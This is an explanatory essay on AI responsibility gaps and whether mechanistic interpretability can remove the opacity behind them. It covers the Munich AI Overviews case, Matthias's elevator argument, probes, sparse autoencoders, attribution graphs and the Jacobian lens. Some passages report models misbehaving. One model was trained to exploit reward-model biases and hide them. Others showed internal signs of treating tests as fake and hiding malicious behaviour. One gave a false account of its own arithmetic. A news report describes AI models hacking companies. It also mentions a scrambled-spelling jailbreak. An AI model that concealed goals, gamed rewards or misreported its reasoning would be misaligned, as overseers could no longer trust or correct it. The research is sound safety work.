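# Can interpretability and better testing remove the opacity behind AI responsibility gaps?

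## What is the opacity premise, and what would it take to remove it?

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. Philosophers have argued about such gaps since 2004, mostly over machines that learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The argument that these gaps exist depends on the opacity premise, which is the claim that the makers and users of a trained neural network cannot know how it works and so cannot foresee what it will do. Research might make this premise false if it describes the present state of engineering, but not if it describes a permanent limit.

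A case before the Regional Court of Munich, which became public in June 2026, shows the kind of harm at issue. Google's AI Overviews, short answers that a language model writes and Google places above its search results, falsely tied two Munich publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. According to a report by The Decoder that SoylentNews reproduced, the court found that the software had confused the publishers with dubious firms and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google argued that users know AI answers can be wrong and should check them. Kumari's *Who's liable when AI gets it wrong?* reports that the court rejected this argument, holding that only Google can correct the system and that the system's false statements belong to Google's own commercial activity.

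So someone was legally answerable, at least to the extent of a temporary injunction, but it is harder to say who was to blame. No Google employee wrote the accusation, and probably none knew of it before the publishers complained.

Nobody typed it, because engineers make such systems by training them. A neural network does a great deal of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a factor called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A unit with three inputs computes f(w₁i₁ + w₂i₂ + w₃i₃) and passes the result to the next layer. Engineers choose the layout and the function but not the weights, which start out as random numbers. A training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with the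 next example, an enormous number of times. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is whatever comes next in it. Later rounds of training favour answers that people rate well.

The result is a file of numbers, billions of them in a large model. It contains no line about Munich publishers that an engineer could find and delete. New York City had the same problem with MyCity, a chatbot it launched in 2024 to advise people on running a business. The bot told owners they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips, and according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, nobody at City Hall had written code to produce that answer.

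### The learning elevator

The argument that machines of this sort leave nobody to blame goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the premise that a person can fairly be blamed for an action only if she knows the particular facts surrounding it (the epistemic condition) and can decide freely among real alternatives (the control condition). In ordinary use, people who should have known the facts also meet the epistemic condition. A driver who never looked in the mirror, for example, cannot excuse himself by saying he did not see the cyclist.

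With an ordinary machine, both conditions are easy to apply. The operating manual specifies what the machine will do, and whoever switches it on accepts responsibility for that. If the machine does something outside the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. In one of Matthias's examples, someone who burns down his own house with a normally burning candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

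Suppose an office tower installs elevators whose controller combines a neural network with reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries out actions and adjusts itself towards those that score well, in this case by shortening passengers' waiting times. One day the controller leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the controller had changed its own parameters since delivery to suit the building's traffic. The manufacturer may even have a mathematical proof that waiting times will eventually settle at the best achievable level, but such a proof doesn't predict individual waits. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly hold the manufacturer responsible for this wait, since the manufacturer could neither predict nor avert it.

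The example rests on a short history of programming in which the programmer gives up control step by step, changing from a "coder" into what Matthias calls a "creator of software organisms". The coder writes every statement and can inspect the program at any moment, so he is responsible for every error in it. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from a stock of written rules, he no longer dictates the order of the steps, but he can still read and correct the rules. Neural networks replace the rules with a matrix of weights, which keep changing if the network goes on learning after delivery. In genetic programming, a simulated evolution produces the program itself, so a layer of machine-made code separates the programmer from his product. Finally, software agents act where the programmer cannot see them, and he may hear of a fault only much later.

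In his conclusion, he gives five reasons why such machines will make errors attributable to neither the designer nor the operator. Not all of these reasons depend on opacity, and which ones do determines how much we could achieve by understanding networks better.

| Reason | What it rests on | If engineers could read the network |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers do not know the exact coding of the finished product and cannot check it for errors | Opacity | The reason shrinks or disappears |
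| Interaction with the operating environment shapes the machine's behaviour | The environment | It stays, because nobody can read next month's passengers |
| Useful machines must learn during operation, and so make mistakes during operation | Trial and error | It stays for as long as the machine keeps experimenting |
| Human supervision is impossible or too expensive | Speed, information and cost | It mostly stays |
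| Society needs these machines, because simple, verifiable algorithms cannot do the work | Demand, together with a lack of verifiable alternatives | It weakens if trained networks become verifiable |

The opacity in the table's top row has two parts. Engineers cannot look at the information that a network stores, and they cannot see what information it lacks, which Matthias thinks is even more important. They can only apply test patterns and watch the output. The worry about missing information is a good one, because testers discover that a controller makes no provision for an event only if they think of that event. In 2004, the impossibility of looking inside could seem like a fact about the architecture. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability now try to explain trained networks by finding the internal computations that cause their behaviour, so evidence could now overturn the claim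 that looking inside is impossible.

Such research would not weaken the argument that machines need to learn during operation. Matthias gives the example of an elevator controller during a week-long conference on the 34th floor. A good controller will start parking idle elevators there and stop when the guests leave. It can only learn to do this by trial and error, so it will sometimes fail. Learning during operation also undermines the evidence from testing, because the network running a month later is not the one that passed the test. A manufacturer can avoid these problems by freezing the weights before delivery, though the model will lose some flexibility and will still encounter inputs that nobody planned for. Many language models run this way and are still useful, so the forecast that practical machines must learn during operation looks too strong.

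Supervision fails more because people lack control than because they lack knowledge. A person cannot approve each move of sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor building, however well she understands the controller. Another example is software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, for use in remote areas with no experienced pathologist. Matthias observes that having an expert there to confirm each diagnosis would make the software unnecessary.

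The opacity argument concerns what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call a culpability gap, a lack of anyone to blame. They describe three other gaps: people cannot explain their own decisions to one another because software stood in between, public agencies cannot explain theirs to citizens, and engineers or users do not see, or do not act on, their duty to prevent harm. Removing opacity would help with some of these gaps more than others. A readable network would help a doctor who cannot tell a patient how the software reached its diagnosis, even if she could foresee its mistakes no better than before. It would change little for an engineer who thinks that preventing harm is someone else's job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that bureaucracies and corporations produce culpability gaps without any learning machine,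 because so many people contribute to the outcome. They warn against "solutionism", the hope that better techniques or new legal tools alone will solve the problem.

### What opacity is, and what it is not

The standard definition of opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the ones that bear on whether she can know and justify the result. It is essentially opaque to her if, given the kind of being she is, she could not know them all. Humphreys had computer simulations in mind. A simulation is opaque even to the people who wrote its model, because the computation runs too fast and too long for anyone to follow. Opacity therefore predates machine learning and can occur without it.

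How opaque a network is depends on which of its steps count as "relevant". Humphreys illustrates this with mathematical proofs, where one reader needs to see a step that another finds too trivial to mention. If the question is whether a developer could have foreseen a certain type of accident, most of the billions of multiplications inside a network may be irrelevant. A researcher who found the few computations that lead a model to confuse two companies would have removed the opacity that matters for the Munich case, even if nearly all the other computations remained opaque.

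Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the system. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) takes this point from Jenna Burrell, who in 2016 described one form of opacity as technical illiteracy, where a user lacks the skill to understand a system that others can understand. Trade secrets have a similar effect, since a company can keep outsiders from seeing what its own engineers know. Neither of these excuses a developer, because the opacity premise concerns what even the best-placed people with full access cannot understand.

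Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines opacity as an inability to survey the steps from input to output soon enough for the responsible person. An explanation that arrives a week after an accident cannot have informed the decision that led to it, though it can inform later decisions.

Unpredictability, which means not being able to tell beforehand what a system will do, is different from opacity. Lawyers have begun to list the two separately. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which is backed by the Ministry of Justice, has issued a legal statement on harm from AI. Mondaq's *AI Liability* summarises the difficulties the statement identifies as an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs, opaque reasoning, and limited user control over outputs. A network that recognises printed letters can be opaque but fairly predictable,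 since nobody can write out the rule by which it tells an A from an H, yet everyone can say what it will answer when it gets a clean A. Conversely, an elevator might run on ten rules that anybody can read, and the building manager still couldn't say when it will strand someone, because that depends on who presses which button.

The two are still connected. Wood and Rebera describe an opaque system that identifies threats for security services and flags an unarmed man. If a guard has to review the footage before anything happens, he sees the mistake and no one acts on it. But if the same system is built into a weapon that engages targets without waiting for approval, its users have to take precautions beforehand. Because the system is opaque, they do not know what types of mistake it makes or what causes them, so they cannot tell which places or conditions to avoid.

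### Unknown or unknowable

According to the abstract of the 2004 paper, the manufacturer is "in principle" incapable of predicting the machine's behaviour. The argument depends heavily on the words "in principle". If developers don't know how their network will behave only because examining it is expensive or they are in a hurry, the "should have known" half of the epistemic condition still applies to them, and their ignorance may itself be a fault. Ignorance excuses every developer, however careful, only if no amount of examination would have let them predict the behaviour.

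Wood and Rebera claim that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle. Their case for opacity in practice is strong. The networks have too many weights and connections for a human to go through, and companies retrain them so often that a new version may replace the old one before anyone has finished reviewing it. Their case for opacity in principle is weaker. They mention underlying mathematics that people may not "(yet)" know, but if people could learn it later, the limit is not one in principle. They also argue that training sets part of the program without a human necessarily overseeing it. That is true, but it doesn't show that nobody could find out afterwards what the training did. Systems that rewrite their own code while running are a harder case, but it is still unclear why people could not use a complete log to determine which code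 ran.

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the inspector's limits. If he is right, more skilled inspectors would not remove it. Whether anything about a trained network is impossible to know is partly a mathematical question, and mathematicians and computer scientists have proved limits that bear on it. We cannot answer it just from the fact that nobody wrote the weights.

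### Kinds and instances

A developer can also have different grades of foresight. Foresight of kinds is knowing that a type of failure will occur at some rate. Foresight of instances is knowing which output will fail and when. The elevator manufacturer lacks foresight of instances, but he almost certainly has foresight of kinds, since he built a machine that learns by making mistakes.

Matthias addresses this objection in a footnote. He grants that a learning machine's behaviour is statistically predictable, but argues that a statistic such as "97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance" does not guarantee against errors, and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. In a fleet of a thousand elevators, the maker can expect about thirty to fall outside that range, but cannot predict which thirty or when one of them will cause a problem.

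It is not clear why responsibility should require a guarantee rather than a rate. Someone who drives drunk does not know whom she will hit, or whether she will hit anyone, but she knows what kind of harm drunk driving leads to. Few people would excuse her because she could not predict the victim or the time. Matthias allows, in another footnote, that the elevator maker might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning of the dangers, though he calls that "a different point". But nobody can warn of a danger without knowing what kind of danger it is, so on his own account, foreseeing the kind of harm is enough to make a manufacturer responsible for something.

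Removing opacity does not always reveal someone to blame. The makers of the lung-cancer software knew its weakness in advance, because they had built it to miss very few cancers and accepted more false alarms in return. A healthy patient who is told he has cancer has suffered a known kind of error. Matthias still thinks it unjust to blame the programmer, who did the best he could while society chose to accept the remaining risk. That seems right as far as it goes, but the programmer's excuse is now that he knew of the risk and took reasonable care, rather than that he could not have known. Other people can examine that claim.

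Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication at the University of California, Davis, defends a similar view in a 2026 paper. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, he holds that people can be responsible for known kinds of failure even if they cannot predict every output. He would trace responsibility through human choices about a system's objective, training and deployment, the user's instructions, and how people look after the system afterwards. His proposal for organising blame is not based on an experiment, and it does not settle responsibility for kinds of failure that nobody had thought of.

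Kinds of failure become known over time, often because one instance has done some damage. In October 2026 McCabe, in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, described a series of attacks since July in which AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others hacked companies and interfered with government websites without their creators' knowledge. The developers could foresee more before the last of these attacks than before the first. Opacity slows this learning. When an aircraft crashes, investigators can use flight recorders and wreckage to work back to a cause. Schliesser argues that language models have no equivalent, so investigators may establish that an output contributed to a disaster and still be unsure which instructions or internal states produced it. They then know that something went wrong once, but not what kind of failure it was.

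### Two ways to remove the premise

Removing the opacity premise could mean achieving complete foresight, so that a developer would know what the system will do for every input and in every situation it might meet. The footnote about the 97% comes close to requiring this, since with anything less the manufacturer would not have known about the executive on the 34th floor. Neither testing nor interpretability is likely to help much by that standard, because a developer who could read the controller perfectly would still not know who its future passengers will be. Hardly any other product would meet the standard either.

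Removing opacity could also mean providing as much foresight as responsibility requires. A developer would need to know which kinds of failure to expect, roughly how often and under what conditions, early enough to act. Foreseeability is already a legal question. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants from pleading that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but as Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains, they may still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

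The lower standard is hard to apply because it doesn't settle how narrowly to define a kind of error. "The model sometimes makes mistakes" is true of every model and doesn't help an engineer decide what to fix. She can test for a narrower kind, such as "the model merges two companies when a search brings up pages about both, and then states the result as fact", and perhaps trace it to a cause inside the network. Google's own defence in Munich, that users know AI answers can be wrong, comes close to admitting that it foresaw errors in the broad sense. Blame would depend on whether its engineers foresaw the narrower kind, or could have if they had looked.

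## What can interpretability show about why a model acts as it does?

The court in Munich could decide its case without knowing what inside Google's software made it confuse two publishers with dubious firms, but an engineer who has to prevent the next mix-up needs to know more. She can read the search query and the retrieved pages, and repeat the search many times, without learning what happened between input and output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out from the network's activations, which are the numbers its units produce while processing a particular text. The weights are the same for every text, so any trace of one particular mistake has to be in the activations.

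*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. This demanding standard suits the problem of responsibility, because a developer who has a satisfying explanation of her model but can't use it to anticipate or prevent anything is no better placed to answer for the model than she was before.

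### Probes

A probe detects one concept that a researcher has chosen in advance. Suppose she wants to know whether a model registers that a passage accuses a company of fraud. She collects passages with and without such accusations, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. Then she trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier is often linear, which means it multiplies each activation by a learned factor, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that this work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers looked for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length and built a rich catalogue of what activations contain.

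A successful probe proves that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes pick up correlations and so need carefully chosen data. If all the fraud passages came from newspapers and all the harmless ones from company websites, the probe may be detecting newspaper writing rather than fraud.

She also has to think of the concept first, so Matthias's complaint about test patterns applies to probes too.

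### Sparse autoencoders

To discover concepts that nobody has named beforehand, researchers divide the network into parts and study what each part does. The obvious parts are single units, and sometimes a unit does match one concept. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He recalled image-recognition networks with a unit that responded to cars, partly because units that responded to wheels were active in the layer just below. In language models, he wrote, most units respond to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units and using each unit for many concepts.

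A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes in x, the list of activations at one point in the model. An encoder converts x into a much longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original from f. Calling the rebuilt version x̂, the training program minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term measures how much information the rebuilding loses. The second adds up the entries of f, which penalises using many of them at once, and λ sets how much accuracy the researchers will give up for a shorter description. Without the second term, the encoder could reproduce the jumble in another form. Minimising the two terms together tends to give a recurring pattern its own entry, which researchers call a feature. They then read the passages in which the feature is most active and name it, or have an AI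 system do so.

Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One represented literal or figurative hedging or hesitation, and another represented genres of music that express discontent. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If this guess is right, 30 million is at most three per cent of them.

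Features also don't always divide concepts neatly. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that a Claude model completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve. Using a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, they found only narrower features that each covered some of the prompts. The problem got worse as they increased the number of features. A broad feature can also fail to activate on cases that narrower features cover. For example, a feature for American cities might be active for all of them except New York and Los Angeles. An auditor who relied on it to flag every mention of an American city would miss those two cities.

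Ameisen and colleagues list poor performance at classifying text and steering models among the documented weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. A developer who already knows which failure to look for may do better with a simple probe, but an autoencoder can find concepts she hadn't thought of.

### Changing an internal state

Finding a pattern of activity doesn't prove that it causes anything. To show that it does, researchers need an experiment in which they let the model process a prompt, overwrite some of its activations partway through, let the rest of the computation run, and compare the output with what the model produces when left alone. Anthropic demonstrated this kind of intervention with "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model in which researchers had strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It brought up the bridge in conversations about other things.

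More informative experiments test a specific claim. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released by Anthropic in October 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features recorded from a prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento". That would be hard to explain if Texas had played no part. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both the intermediate step and a shortcut.

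Another of their experiments produced an error similar to the one in the Munich case. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies that it can't find a sports figure of that name. The researchers found a group of features for being unable to answer, which are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. Features for familiar names and topics, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. When the researchers strengthened the familiar-name features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. They also found some evidence that a false answer about an author's papers had arisen in this way without any intervention, because the author's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model could not correctly name a paper.

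An engineer who knows about this mechanism can expect falsehoods about people and firms whose names appear often in the training text but with few facts about them, and she can test for this. That is more specific than knowing that "the model sometimes makes mistakes", though she still can't predict which question will produce the next falsehood. Google's software may have failed for a quite different reason, but the example shows that research inside a network can help engineers foresee kinds of failure.

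The experimental results are less clear than the best examples suggest. Strengthening the features for unknown names did not by itself make Haiku refuse the question about Michael Jordan. The researchers often had to push features far beyond their ordinary strength to get an interesting effect, in one case to six times the level recorded in a normal prompt. They take this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Such strong interventions may also put the model in a state that no real input would produce, which makes the results an uncertain guide to ordinary use.

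### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers have to propose a mechanism before an experiment can confirm it, and attribution graphs are one way to generate proposals. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps from one prompt to one output word, in which the points are features and the lines show how they influence one another.

To build one, researchers need a more readable imitation of the model. Current language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and layers that process the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues train a "cross-layer transcoder" to imitate the processing layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it is trained for reconstruction and sparsity, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so its features describe steps of a computation.

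Then they run a prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed, and wherever the imitation gets a value wrong they insert a correction, which they call an error node. With these additions the imitation matches the original exactly on that prompt, and each feature's direct influence on a later one is a simple product:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is how active the earlier feature is, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to the later one. A feature's total input is the sum of all the influences that arrive at it. The complete graph can have millions of lines, so a program removes the points that contribute least. This typically cuts the number of points to a tenth, but loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explains. The researchers then group similar features by hand, and finally test the suggested steps by intervening in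 the original model.

Researchers have traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. Children learn to add the ones, carry the ten and add the tens, but Haiku works along several paths in parallel. On one path, features that respond to the rough size of the numbers combine "near 36" with "near 60" and activate a feature for a sum near 92. On another, features respond only to the last digits. A final 6 and a final 9 together activate what the researchers call a lookup-table feature, which works like a memorised line in an addition table and activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

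When the researchers reversed the activity of the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98. The answer was still about the right size, but its last digit was now the one produced by adding 9 and 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The account can therefore be used to predict which part of the answer will be wrong, but not always what will replace it.

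Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same parallel paths as before and no trace of carrying. According to them, the model learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training text but learned to add by a different process. So a developer can't remove opacity by asking the model what it did.

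The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside explicit arithmetic problems, including in a table of astronomical measurements and a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. In the reference, the model had to supply the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 corresponds to 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one that adds 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The same mechanism served several tasks, and a developer needs such shared mechanisms if the explanation of one error is to help with the next.

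Addition is close to a best case for interpreting features, because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and the researchers could plot what each feature does on every one. Before that, they had labelled some features from examples of text alone and made numerous mistakes, such as taking the feature for adding 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5. Nobody can list all the ways a request might be harmful, so labels for features related to harmful requests are presumably less reliable.

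### Looking for a planted goal

Developers worry more about hidden tendencies than about arithmetic, so Anthropic ran what is now called an auditing game, which Amodei describes briefly. A "red team" deliberately introduced a flaw into a model, and several "blue teams" had to find it. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. This is encouraging, but the blue teams knew that there was a flaw to find, which the developer of a new model does not. Amodei also doesn't say whether the teams that used the tools would have failed without them.

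Lindsey and colleagues looked more closely at the inside of a model with a planted goal. Marks and colleagues had trained it to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The training text included fictional research claiming, for instance, that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for acting on some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model then began to act on biases it had only read about, such as a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

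Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but in only one of the same prompts without that format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48 per cent to about 12 per cent. In another test, the model ended an answer about law schools with advice to call the emergency number in 42 per cent of samples and with advice to vote in 56 per cent. Suppressing the features reduced these rates to 6 and 0 per cent.

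These are large effects on behaviour that the model did not disclose when asked. But the researchers knew what Marks and colleagues had planted, so their search was far easier than an auditor's would be. The bias features also explained less of the model's behaviour on recipes. Asked in one word for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but the bias features contributed only weakly. Training had also created a more direct route from anything to do with recipes to chocolate. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables" in this instance, but an engineer who found and removed the hidden goal might leave the direct route in place.

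### Reading words before the model writes them

A newer method needs no dictionary of features. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates an internal state into the words that it disposes the model to write, now or later. For each layer they calculate how a small change in the activations would alter the activations at the final layer, both at the same word and at later ones. They average the result over a thousand prompts, so that what remains is a general tendency and not the effect of one context. The average is a matrix, J. For an activation h, the lens gives

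lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the model's own table for turning final activations into scores for words, "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" converts the scores into probabilities. What comes out is a ranked list of words.

When the researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and told the model to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the lens's list included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In tests of the model's conduct, the lens showed words for leverage, manipulation and panic that were not explicit in the output. Sometimes it showed "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model was processing the situation as a test. Removing those internal states could bring out previously unseen malicious behaviour, which is a problem for judging a model by its behaviour in tests. The lens also showed "reward" and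 "bias" in the model trained to please reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in another trained to write malicious code.

The same researchers then used the finding to change a model. If the states that lead to words also guide computation that the model doesn't put into words, then training it to say something when interrupted should also affect what it does when it isn't interrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone stopped it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in conversations without interruptions, and the improvement largely disappeared when they removed the states that the training had implanted. They had used an account of a mechanism to develop a working method of control and had evidence that it worked for the expected reason, which is roughly what Sharkey and colleagues' definition requires.

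The lens assigns a direction only to words or pieces of words in the model's vocabulary, but many ideas take several of these to express. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Most of a model's features lie outside what the lens can read, and a model can still write fluently and make many automatic inferences when the readable part is suppressed. A harmful tendency that worked through those automatic processes might never appear in the lens's list.

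Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. The company invited outside commentary on the 2026 paper, and *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes contributions from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of the brain had inspired the work. Commentary is not the same as replication, but outsiders can examine the lens's output for open models, whose weights are public.

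### How much remains unexplained

The examples above are successes that the researchers selected. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Measurements also show that the imitation differs from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model on prompts that the model completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Without corrections, the imitation chose the same next word as the model for half of them. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features left a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. Error nodes in the graph make up the difference, but nobody can interpret them. They also don't guarantee that the imitation reaches its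 result by the same steps as the original. When the researchers made the same change in both, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but became less similar over the layers that followed.

Some gaps arise because the method copies the model's attention patterns and so can't explain them. Given three options for the year the Second World War ended, Haiku picks (B), 1945. The graph shows that Haiku wrote "B" because a feature marked B as the correct answer, but not how it determined that 1945 was correct. Anthropic's researchers have since extended the method to attention, but many questions remain open.

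Unusual inputs cause a more worrying gap. When the researchers disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused it. But nearly all the points in the graph for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The tool is weakest on inputs unlike the training text, where a developer has the least reason to expect normal behaviour and most needs the tool.

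For this reason, a search that finds no problems proves little. Lindsey and colleagues say there is "a very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the computation that matters for safety, and that finding no problems should only modestly reduce suspicion of a model. A company therefore can't cite such a search as proof that its model is safe. Finding a problem is much stronger evidence. If an engineer finds a mechanism for false answers and confirms it by experiment, her company can no longer say that nobody could have known about that kind of error.

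The methods are better suited to investigating an accident than to monitoring. With Haiku, when researchers could read a graph at all, they usually understood the overall picture within one or two hours, and the experiments to confirm it took longer. A company could spend that long on one answer that ruined somebody's business, but not on every answer it gives the public. Schliesser's objection that language models have no equivalent of a flight recorder is therefore too strong, if the company has kept the exact version of the model and the full input it was given. An outside investigator would need access to both, and would get an explanation in perhaps one case in four.

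### Amodei's deadline

Amodei does not regard opacity as permanent. He writes that within a few years researchers identified millions of concepts in a commercial model and began to trace the steps between them, after decades in which conventional wisdom held that nobody could see inside these "black boxes". He hopes for a kind of brain scan for models that would have a high probability of revealing a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive. He said he would bet strongly on reaching that point within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's nearer goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

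Interpretability has progressed since then, partly through the Jacobian lens, and more people are working on the problem. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that a yearly workshop on trustworthy language technology had 13 papers on explainability in 2026, up from 2 the year before, and attributes the increase to mechanistic interpretability. But a method that gives a satisfying account of a quarter of prompts is far from detecting most problems reliably, and its inventors warn against using it to certify that a model is safe.

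Judging by the 2026 survey, Anthropic will probably miss its 2027 goal, though the longer bet remains open. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and they warn that it may widen as models grow. They say it is not clear that current methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly. They also list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk.

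Researchers disagree about what to aim for in the meantime. The ambitious approach, one of those Barez and colleagues distinguish, seeks a complete account of the mechanisms in a network. Lindsey and colleagues found that describing even simple responses faithfully apparently requires an overwhelmingly large graph, and some critics think models are too complex for any complete account. A pragmatic approach judges each method by whether it helps with a particular safety task. A developer who wants to know why her model confuses two companies needs only the pragmatic approach to succeed, and it has already done so on a handful of errors in one small model.

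## Can knowing the mechanism predict behaviour nobody has seen?

An engineer who has found out why her model confuses two companies can use the explanation in three ways. She can diagnose a failure, showing after a complaint what produced the false statement. She can monitor the model, watching for the same internal pattern while it answers the public and holding back an answer when the pattern appears. She can also forecast failures, working out before release which searches will mislead the model, including searches nobody has tried. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide the uses of interpretability similarly in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, and treat prediction as the strongest test of whether anyone understands a model.

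The opacity premise is about foresight, so only forecasting contradicts it directly. Diagnosis comes too late to prevent the harm it explains, but switching off the suspected mechanism in an experiment helps to prove what caused that harm. Diagnosis can also improve later forecasts. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that investigators could use a company's logs to identify what in the input led to an incident, then generate similar inputs to see what else goes wrong. Monitoring warns the developer just before the user sees the answer, which may be early enough to stop the answer but not to decide whether the product should be on sale.

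### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing the mechanism behind a model's answers helps to tell the right ones from the wrong ones when the questions change. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. One of their five tasks is to decide whether an item's price lies between two amounts. The proposed mechanism has intermediate steps, such as checking whether the price is above the lower amount.

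The researchers find the part of the activations that stores an intermediate result. When a new question arrives, they copy that part into several other questions that the model has already answered correctly, and see whether the answers change as they should. With k such transplants, the score is

score = (1/k) Σᵢ [aᵢ = a*]

where aᵢ is the model's answer after transplant i, a* is the answer that should follow from the copied result, and the bracket counts as 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't. A low score suggests that the model did not reach its answer in the usual way, so the answer is more likely to be wrong. Huang and colleagues call this counterfactual simulation.

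They compared it with the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to the words of its own answer, and with probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. For each task they made two changes that should not matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. The table below covers four of the ten changes. Its last three columns give the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect method would give 1.

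| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence (best version) | Probe on the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Which person does the sentence call for? Names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, with different worked examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
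| Multiple-choice exam questions, with distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

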